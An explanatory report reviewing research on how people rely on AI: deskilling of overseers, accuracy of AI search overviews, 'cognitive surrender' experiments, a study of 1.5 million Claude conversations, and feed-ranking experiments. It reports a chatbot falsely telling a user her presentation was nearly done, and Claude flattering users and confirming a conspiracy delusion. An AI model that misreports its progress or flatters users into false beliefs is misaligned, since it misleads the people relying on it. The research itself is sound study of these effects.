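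In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, and therefore of his mind. By the same reasoning, a doctor with a reliable AI system may not have lost a skill, because she and the system have it together. Testing her without the system would then measure only part of that skill.

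Clark and Chalmers's argument that a tool can count as part of someone's mind is a good reply to anyone who thinks every lost skill is a harm, but it doesn't work well for oversight. One of their conditions was that the person trusts the tool's contents more or less automatically. They also suggested that he should have consciously accepted those contents in the past. An overseer is supposed to question the AI's output, and its judgment of a new patient is one she has never considered before. She becomes less useful as a check on the system as she comes to trust it automatically.

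A more practical test is to ask which skills a person needs to notice that a tool is wrong.

| Tool | What people practice less | What they need to notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Long multiplication | A rough idea of the answer |
| Satellite navigation | Remembering routes | Knowing roughly where the destination is |
| AI that marks growths in the bowel | Searching the bowel wall | Searching the bowel wall |
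| AI that writes code | Writing and debugging code | Reading and debugging code |
| AI that summarizes loan files | Reading bank statements | Reading bank statements |

Someone who means to calculate 412 × 0.19 but types 412 × 1.9 gets 782.8. She can tell this is wrong without long multiplication if she knows that a fifth of 400 is 80. A doctor has no similar shortcut for noticing a bowel growth that an AI failed to mark. She has to search the bowel wall as carefully as she would have without AI.

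Gutoreva and colleagues point out that generative AI, unlike a calculator, also weighs evidence and alternatives, which people would otherwise do themselves to check an answer. They conclude that the danger is delegation without clear boundaries, rather than deskilling itself. One such boundary is a requirement that the AI justify its claims and show where it is uncertain.

The test also shows which skills people can safely lose. A programmer can forget the exact wording of a command, because the computer will usually reject a mistake, but she needs to be able to debug. Shen and Tamkin's result is worrying because AI users fell furthest behind in debugging. Losing the ability to check a tool does little harm if the tool is almost never wrong and always available. One person can also rely on a colleague for a skill, but this stops working if the whole profession stops practicing it.

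### Keeping skills in use

People may have to deliberately practice the skills they need to catch errors. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, compares overseers to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. It argues that institutions should require similar practice from people who work with AI. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that isn't possible. But nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

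At the bank, a credit officer who handles 20 files a day could assess one of those each day without AI. At half an hour per file, this would take about ten hours a month. If the bank already has her give her own answer before seeing the AI's on a sample of files, those files could also serve as practice. A new officer would need much more practice because she hasn't built the skill yet, and the bank might have her assess her first few hundred files without AI.

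It is unclear whether one file a day would be enough. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, yet their detection rate fell. If AI caused the decline, regular practice without it did not prevent it. The bank should therefore also check the officer's unaided decisions to see whether she still knows how to read a bank statement but no longer reads it carefully.

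## Taking answers from chatbots and AI search

A bank can make its credit officer practice reading bank statements, but nobody arranges such practice for people who ask a chatbot or a search engine questions at home. Suppose the man whose loan the bank refused wants to know whether a lender may hold parental leave against him. A few years ago, he would have had to choose among links to a consumer group, a law firm, a newspaper and a forum. Now he may get one paragraph based on pages that an AI system has already found, selected and weighed.

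The paragraph saves him time and may well be better than what he would have worked out himself. But he can't see which pages the system left out or whether the ones it used agreed.

### One answer in place of a list

Most people who get answers from AI probably get them from Google, which places "AI Overviews" above its ordinary search results. Google reports that more than two billion people see these overviews. Unlike chatbot users, these people didn't choose to ask an AI system, and many may not realize that one wrote the answer.

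In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI overview for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Less experienced searchers may see more overviews, since they are more likely to type a full question than a few keywords.

Nearly 30% of the websites that the overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so the applicant can't count on finding all of an overview's sources by scrolling down. The selection may still be good, since the cited websites were more credible on average than the ones on that page.

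Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. They found no support for 11.0%. About 4% contradicted the cited page, and for the other 7% the researchers' software found nothing relevant in the text it could retrieve, so some of those claims may be true. The quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the overview reported them. Citations to reputable sources are therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

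The style of the answer gives no warning either. On a forum, bad spelling or an angry tone may put a reader on guard, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. Freire, Nahon and colleagues argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that readers infer a mind behind fluent, relevant language because only people used to produce it, and so treat the system as they would a friend or a trusted expert. They suspect that knowing it is a computer may not prevent this. Their paper reviews theories and earlier research, so it explains why people might trust fluent answers too much but doesn't measure how often they do.

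### How often people open the sources

Readers could catch unsupported claims by opening the cited pages, but they rarely do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits.

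*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which appears to analyze the same data, also reports that people were more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary. It notes that the comparison can't show cause and effect. Google shows summaries mainly for questions, and people might have clicked less after those searches anyway.

A randomized field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues avoids this problem. In it, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and did not make people more satisfied with their searches. The gap in Pew's data was 47%, so the summaries probably caused most of it. The experiment is strong evidence that AI Overviews take clicks away from websites, which Google has long denied, according to Thubron in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

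People who don't click aren't necessarily trusting the summary blindly. Someone who wants the date of a public holiday has no reason to open a link, and even without a summary people clicked in only about one visit in seven. But at Pew's rate, readers would follow a link inside the summary about ten times in 1,000 visits, and they might not pick the page behind the faulty claim, so corrections from readers will be rare.

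Fewer clicks also mean less money for the websites that supply the facts. At least half of the pages the overviews cite carry advertising. Xu and colleagues mention a travel blog, The Planet D, that shut down after its traffic fell by 90%. If many other sites close, readers who want to check an answer will have fewer independent pages to check it against.

### How accurate the answers about news are

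One of the largest tests of AI answers about news comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit.

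The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and some kind of problem in 81%, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The 45% covers more than factual errors. The most common fault was poor sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a broadcaster that never made it, which ASIS International puts at 31% of answers. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports invented or outdated details in 20%, which is closer to what most readers would call an error. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in less than 25%.

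The judges worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, and they may have been stricter about attribution than an ordinary reader. The test is also more than a year old, and the assistants were already improving. The share of answers to questions about BBC news that had significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the larger study.

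The EBU's 45% can't be compared directly with the 11% that Xu and colleagues found in 2026, because the EBU counted whole answers and Xu and colleagues counted single claims. If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 44% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The two studies also tested different products on different questions, so they can't show whether AI answers became more accurate between 2025 and 2026.

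### Cognitive surrender

People might leave the sources unopened because they have already thought about the answer and found it plausible. To find out whether they think about it at all, researchers need questions that people can check in their heads. For example, if a kettle and a mug cost €44 together, and the kettle costs €40 more than the mug, how much does the mug cost? Many people immediately think of €4, but the correct answer is €2. If the mug cost €4, the kettle would cost €44 and the total would be €48.

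Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles like this in each of three experiments. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on the same screen, and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others. It always included a short, confident explanation.

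Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition from slow deliberation. Shaw and Nave propose AI as a third system, outside the brain, that can assist the other two or replace them. They distinguish cognitive surrender, which is adopting a chatbot's answer with minimal scrutiny, from offloading, in which a person still uses the answer as one input to her own reasoning. They also see surrender as broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating rather than just making a particular error.

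In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. The second experiment, with 485 people, limited some of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a ticket to a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right.

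| Puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

(In the second and third experiments, the last two columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. The "no chatbot" column covers everyone, on a single puzzle.)

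Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles with or without the chatbot. When the chatbot was right, though, its regular users did better in 30 seconds than people working alone did with unlimited time. Payment and feedback helped more. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the share who rejected a wrong answer rose from 20% to 42%, and they also became slightly more likely to accept a right one. Because the same people got both, we can't tell which helped. Even with payment and feedback, when the chatbot was wrong, its regular users did far worse than people working without it.

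Shaw and Nave then pooled the experiments with a small online replication of the first, for a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who enjoy demanding thought or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

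The 73% is Shaw and Nave's measure of cognitive surrender, but it probably overstates how many people the chatbot misled. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer that the faulty chatbot offered, so some of the people counted as following it would have made the same mistake without it. The better measure is the increase in wrong answers when the chatbot was faulty, from 54% to 69%. The 73% also includes anyone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, because the researchers could see people's answers but not how they reached them.

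The effect on confidence is harder to explain away, and it matters because people who feel sure of an answer have less reason to check a source. People with the chatbot were on average 77% confident in their answers, compared with 65% for those without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half of the time. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong on a given puzzle. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a preprint from July, points in the same direction. The effect in its title appeared even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

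### Whether the puzzles resemble daily use

No popular chatbot is wrong on half of the simple questions people ask it. Participants were used to chatbots that usually answer short puzzles correctly, and nobody had told them that this one would be different. It was reasonable for many of them to follow it, much as it was for the radiologists whose simulated AI began with ten correct suggestions. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

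The first experiment shows that people can't reliably tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, but its figures suggest they could still be better off using one. If people behaved as they did in the experiment but used a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone. They would gain slightly even from a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time.

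In other ways, the puzzles probably make people look more careful than they are in daily life. Anyone can check the price of the mug in ten seconds, but the loan applicant would have to find and read the law on lending. The experiments also took place in one sitting, so they can't show whether people become complacent and check less after months of mostly good answers.

The improvement in the third experiment is the least likely to carry over outside the experiment. It depended partly on telling people immediately whether they had been right, which they seldom learn so quickly in ordinary life. If a chatbot wrongly tells the applicant that the bank did nothing unlawful, he will drop the matter and never learn that he had a case.

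### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contain

Many of the questions people bring to a chatbot have no correct answer, such as whether to forgive a friend or leave a job. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that such conversations were undermining people's own judgment. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025.

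They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Anthropic illustrates each of these with someone deciding whether to quit her job:

| Type of distortion | Example | Conversations with severe potential for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude gives her a false idea of how well suited she is to other work | About 1 in 1,300 |
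| Value judgment | She starts to weigh job titles and pay above the creative work she cares about | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | She sends a cover letter that Claude wrote, stressing qualifications she isn't sure she has | About 1 in 6,000 |

"Severe" means, for example, that Claude confirmed a delusion, or that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of her life. Mild cases were much more common, with each type occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. A mild case could be as minor as someone asking whether to send a message now.

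The risk was highest in personal matters. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (a chart published by Anthropic shows about 9.5%). The rate was about 5% for health and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In conversations about relationships, Claude sometimes labeled a partner "toxic" or "manipulative" after hearing only one side, or wrote messages that users seemed to send word for word.

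These figures measure the potential for harm rather than harm itself, because the definitions depend on a person's real values, which are rarely clear from a transcript. If someone asks Claude to write a difficult message to her sister, the conversation could look much the same whether she is avoiding the question of what she wants to say or knows exactly what she wants to say but is bad at writing.

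Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs in conversations that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. Some users wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. The researchers think these rates are probably a lower bound, since most people who regret something don't go back and tell the chatbot.

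A small version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with a human rating of "severe". Errors matter most for the rarest category. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, such mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the cases it reported. The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which would make the reported rates too low. The severe rates are therefore best read as rough orders of magnitude. The contrast between relationships and software is more reliable, because error rates would have to differ greatly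 between the two topics to produce a gap that large.

Even a very low rate would affect many people. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300, is 76,000 conversations a day.

Claude rarely imposed any of this on people. Anthropic stresses that users asked what to do or whether they were wrong, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or judgment. But it stayed high when they had come to believe something false and acted on it, presumably because they still believed it.

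User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, and training a chatbot to earn good ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers tested part of this worry on 360 artificial prompts, using a model that Anthropic trains to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing the answers this model scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. The test showed no sign of the vicious circle that Mitchell and colleagues fear for AI agents, or that ordinary training removes the problem.

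In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether this reflects changes in Claude, in who uses it, in who leaves ratings, or in how willing people are to discuss their troubles with it.

### Flattery and persuasion

Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it more often did so by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared.

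Transcripts can't show whether flattery changes people, because those who seek reassurance may already have made up their minds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In two experiments with about 1,600 people, some got advice on a personal conflict from a chatbot that took their side, and others from one that didn't. The flattered participants became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, which matches the favorable ratings in the Claude data, and were more willing to use that chatbot again. Because the researchers assigned people to a chatbot at random, their results are better evidence than the Claude data that the flattery itself was responsible. However, they measured only what people intended to do straight afterwards, so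 the study doesn't show whether any friendships ended.

Chatbots can also change people's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive models packed their replies with factual claims, and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so readers who are impressed by the number of facts in an answer may be persuaded by false claims.

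People in that study knew they were in a debate, but search summaries may influence people who only want information. Xu and colleagues cite a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which reading AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies.

Chatbots can also persuade people to doubt false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

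This result is impressive, because many psychologists had thought that evidence hardly affects such beliefs. The conversations also did more for people's epistemic agency than a verdict would have, because people set out their own reasons and the model answered them with evidence they could weigh. But they mostly had to take the model's facts on trust, and the researchers had instructed it to argue for the truth. A sycophantic chatbot may tell the same believer that his theory has merit. In the worst of the Claude conversations, users claimed that a conspiracy was watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

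### What daily users feel they gain

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that daily chatbot users most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. The study covered 51 users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews, and observation of people at home and at work. Participants felt better at completing tasks, thinking clearly, handling emotions and dealing with other people, and some felt better at dealing with institutions.

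They knew chatbots make mistakes, and mostly didn't mind. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda had asked one to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she believed chatbots had helped her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a cult. After a chatbot gave a medical student investment advice containing a made-up figure, he said his trust couldn't be broken "because I never had it in the first place".

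These people don't believe everything they read, so they have not surrendered in that sense. But saying that a chatbot is unreliable is easier than checking its answers, and the student noticed the invented figure only after a long exchange. Warnings that chatbots make mistakes may have little effect on people who already know this and use chatbots for other reasons.

Beacock and colleagues describe the gains as perceived. Most of them work for Google, which sells AI products, or for the consultancy Gemic. They recruited only people who used chatbots daily, which excluded anyone who had tried one and given up. A woman in Singapore credited AI with her better pay and the respect of her colleagues, but she can't know how her career would have gone without it. Many participants also worried about what they might be losing. One was about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum when he told himself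 to do it in his head.

The Claude study and the interviews may partly describe the same behavior, one through transcripts and the other through participants' own accounts. One interview participant said AI had helped her leave an unfaithful boyfriend. If her conversations had been in the Claude data, the classifier might have flagged them because a chatbot was judging her partner and telling her what to do. A transcript can't establish whether she was acting on her own values. Her satisfaction can't either, because users who had adopted false beliefs were also satisfied.

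The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. Angela, an American with several jobs, a recent bereavement and little contact with friends or family, relied on a chatbot as trainer, nutritionist and adviser. In the Claude data, vulnerability and dependence were associated with a higher risk of distorted beliefs and actions. So those who feel they gain most may also be hurt most by a bad answer, and they have fewer people around them who might notice.

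In a more hopeful example, a father in Singapore who knew nothing about support services for his autistic son, and didn't know what to ask, felt able to test whether clinicians knew their subject after using a chatbot. He used AI to question experts he had previously had to believe, and their answers could also expose the chatbot's mistakes. The loan applicant could likewise ask a chatbot what to ask his bank. Even if the chatbot is wrong about the law, he can still find out from the bank how it treated the three months when his income fell.

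## Choosing among options that AI has ranked

A chatbot gives the loan applicant one answer, but much of the software he uses gives him several options and lets him choose. He might compare lenders on a website, scroll through a social media feed or search online for a better-paid job. The software determines which options he sees first and which he never sees. Political theorists use the term "agenda control" for this kind of influence over which options reach the people choosing.

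### How a ranking system works

A ranking system starts with a pool of candidates, such as the posts that could appear in someone's feed. For each one, it predicts how likely she is to respond in various ways. It then combines these predictions into a score, for example:

**score = chance of a click × value of a click + chance of a comment × value of a comment**

A ranking system puts the highest-scoring options first, records what the user does and uses that record to improve its next predictions. Social media platforms mostly pick items they expect to generate engagement, such as views, clicks and watch time, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

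The ranking depends on the value assigned to each action as well as on the predictions. Suppose a click is worth one point and a comment five. A news report that 10% of people would click on and 1% would comment on scores 0.15. An angry post about the same event, which 6% would click on and 4% would comment on, scores 0.26 and ranks first. If a comment were worth only one point, the news report would rank first, with 0.11 to the post's 0.10. How much a comment should be worth depends on what the platform wants to achieve, so better predictions can't settle it.

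### Why clicks are a poor guide to what people want

People tend to choose from the top of a list, so their clicks partly reflect the order in which they saw the items. If two articles are equally appealing, but readers click on the first item 10% of the time and the second 4% of the time, then after 1,000 visits the article that happened to start on top will have 100 clicks and the other will have 40. A system that uses clicks to measure interest will rate the first article two and a half times as appealing and keep it on top, where it will collect more clicks that seem to confirm the rating.

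Engineers can find this mistake by swapping the order of the articles for some readers, but an article that never appears gets no clicks, however good it is.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed how strongly earlier choices can influence later ones. More than 14,000 people could listen to unknown songs and download them. Some saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest varied greatly from group to group. Sorting the songs by downloads made success more unequal and harder to predict.

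With political content, the loop may also push people toward extremes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together led people to consume more extreme content.

Even when ranking doesn't affect what people click, their clicks can be a misleading guide to what they want, because people click on things they would rather not see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) surveyed Twitter users about posts the platform's algorithm had selected and posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed users more emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected to those in chronological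 order.

Software can also change the judgments it may later learn from. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. If the system were then trained on their final answers as if they were independent human opinions, it would be learning partly from its own answers.

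### A shortlist of ten

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology executive, describes a recruiter who approves the final choice after an AI system has decided which applicants deserve her attention. It gives no data on how much this filtering matters, but a simple calculation shows how it could.

An employer receives 500 applications, and the system shows the recruiter ten. Assume that the ten include the best applicant 60% of the time. Then:

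**chance of hiring the best applicant = chance that the shortlist includes that person × chance that the recruiter then picks them**

Even a perfect recruiter would hire the best applicant only 60% of the time, so training cannot raise a recruiter's success rate above that. A recruiter who picks correctly half of the time when the best applicant is among her options would hire that applicant 30% of the time overall.

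She also can't see the loss. The strongest candidate on any shortlist will probably do the job well, and if so, she has no reason to wonder about the other 490 applicants. Her review can remove a weak candidate from the shortlist but can't restore a strong one the system left out.

The system may still be worth using. Ten applicants chosen at random would include the best one only 2% of the time. Reading all 500 applications at two minutes each would take the recruiter almost 17 hours, and by the end she might do worse than the system.

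The system can't easily detect its own mistakes either. If it learns from how well new employees perform, it gets data only on people it shortlisted, just as a bank gets repayment data only on people it lent to. If it underrates applicants who took parental leave, few of them will be hired, so it will have little data that could reveal the error.

The employer could test this by adding five randomly chosen rejected applicants to each shortlist, without telling the recruiter which ones they are. Over 50 vacancies, she would assess 250 rejected applicants. If she thought 13 were worth interviewing, the system would be leaving out about 25 such people per vacancy, more than the ten it shows her. The test would show whether ten places are too few or the ranking is poor, but not how often she misses the very best applicant.

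### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best evidence on how ranking affects people's views comes from social media, where researchers can change some users' feeds and compare those users with others. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several such experiments.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with feeds that put the newest posts first. The experiment covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that, on Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources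 rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But after three months, these users' political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

A second experiment tested the popular theory that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users. For three months, they reduced content from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% of what some of these users saw. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. A third experiment, which removed reshared posts, also left polarization unchanged.

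Meta could not block publication, but it influenced the research questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the professor whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, thought this had reduced the academics' independence, although he called the studies rigorous.

### Newer experiments on X

Researchers have since run such experiments without a platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered posts on X, formerly Twitter, as people opened the site. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, or hostility to the other party. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others.

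Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, but this effect did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

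In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before.

| Change compared with people who kept their old feed | Switched to the algorithm | Switched to chronological order |
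|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

All four changes in the last column could be due to chance. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and conservatives, and less than half as many posts from news organizations. Switching it on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back.

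In the longest of the newer experiments, Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 participants. One ranking moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from a politically varied set of reliable sources. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

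The result needs some caution because Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the effect is similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Participants who saw the new rankings had slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X, which suggests that a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

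### Why the results differ

The length of the experiments doesn't explain much. The 2020 studies suggested that three months might have been too short to show an effect, but Piccardi and colleagues found one after a week. Which posts each experiment targeted probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts specifically, while Nyhan and colleagues reduced everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos.

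The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. Political posts made up about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw in 2020, compared with about a third of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the participants had to have some politics in their feeds to qualify for the study. Still, reordering a feed that contains little politics can't change political attitudes much.

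Another explanation is that the 2020 experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching off X's algorithm. A partial explanation is that people who tried the algorithm began following conservative activists and kept seeing their posts in the chronological feed. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways that made the algorithm affect them more.

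The findings also depend on which outcome is measured. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events but none in hostility between parties, which may be harder to change.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect, but their study could only rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The average effect on polarization in the six-month experiment was 0.027 standard deviations, so the two results are compatible. Together, the experiments suggest that ranking can change political attitudes, usually by a small amount. They can't show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists might then start writing different posts.

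### When software suggests the words

A writing assistant also chooses among options when it suggests one of the many ways a person could continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to suggest arguments for one side. The suggestions influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

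In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested whether warnings reduce the influence of a biased assistant. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, again the opinions of those who used a biased assistant moved toward its position. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Most people hadn't noticed that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

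People's opinions shifted less when they read the same arguments as ordinary text than when they got them as suggestions while writing. Perhaps people treat a sentence as their own once they have accepted it into their text. The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided and measured opinions soon after the task, so the results don't show how much an ordinary assistant changes people's minds or for how long.

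### The illusion of opting

Someone who accepts a suggested sentence or clicks on the first result could have done otherwise. Ji argues that being able to do otherwise isn't enough for decisions that set the course of a life. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" to mean facing a decision that will change you, is hard to reverse, and closes off another life you might have had. She contrasted it with converting, in which someone is pushed into a new outlook, and drifting, in which someone ends up in a future through inertia. Ji calls it an "illusion of opting" when AI makes converting or drifting look like a real choice.

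Ji gives the example of a student who picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs the degree used to lead to. A system that ranks careers could estimate her chance of getting a job, but not whether she will value the life that comes with it. She may never consider that question if the system presents computer science as her best match.

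In Ji's account, the illusion can arise even when people have plenty of options, because they lose the ability to question and revise the path in front of them. People can also lose real alternatives while formally keeping a choice. If every employer in a town uses the same ranking system, an applicant with a low score can apply to all of them without anyone reading her application.

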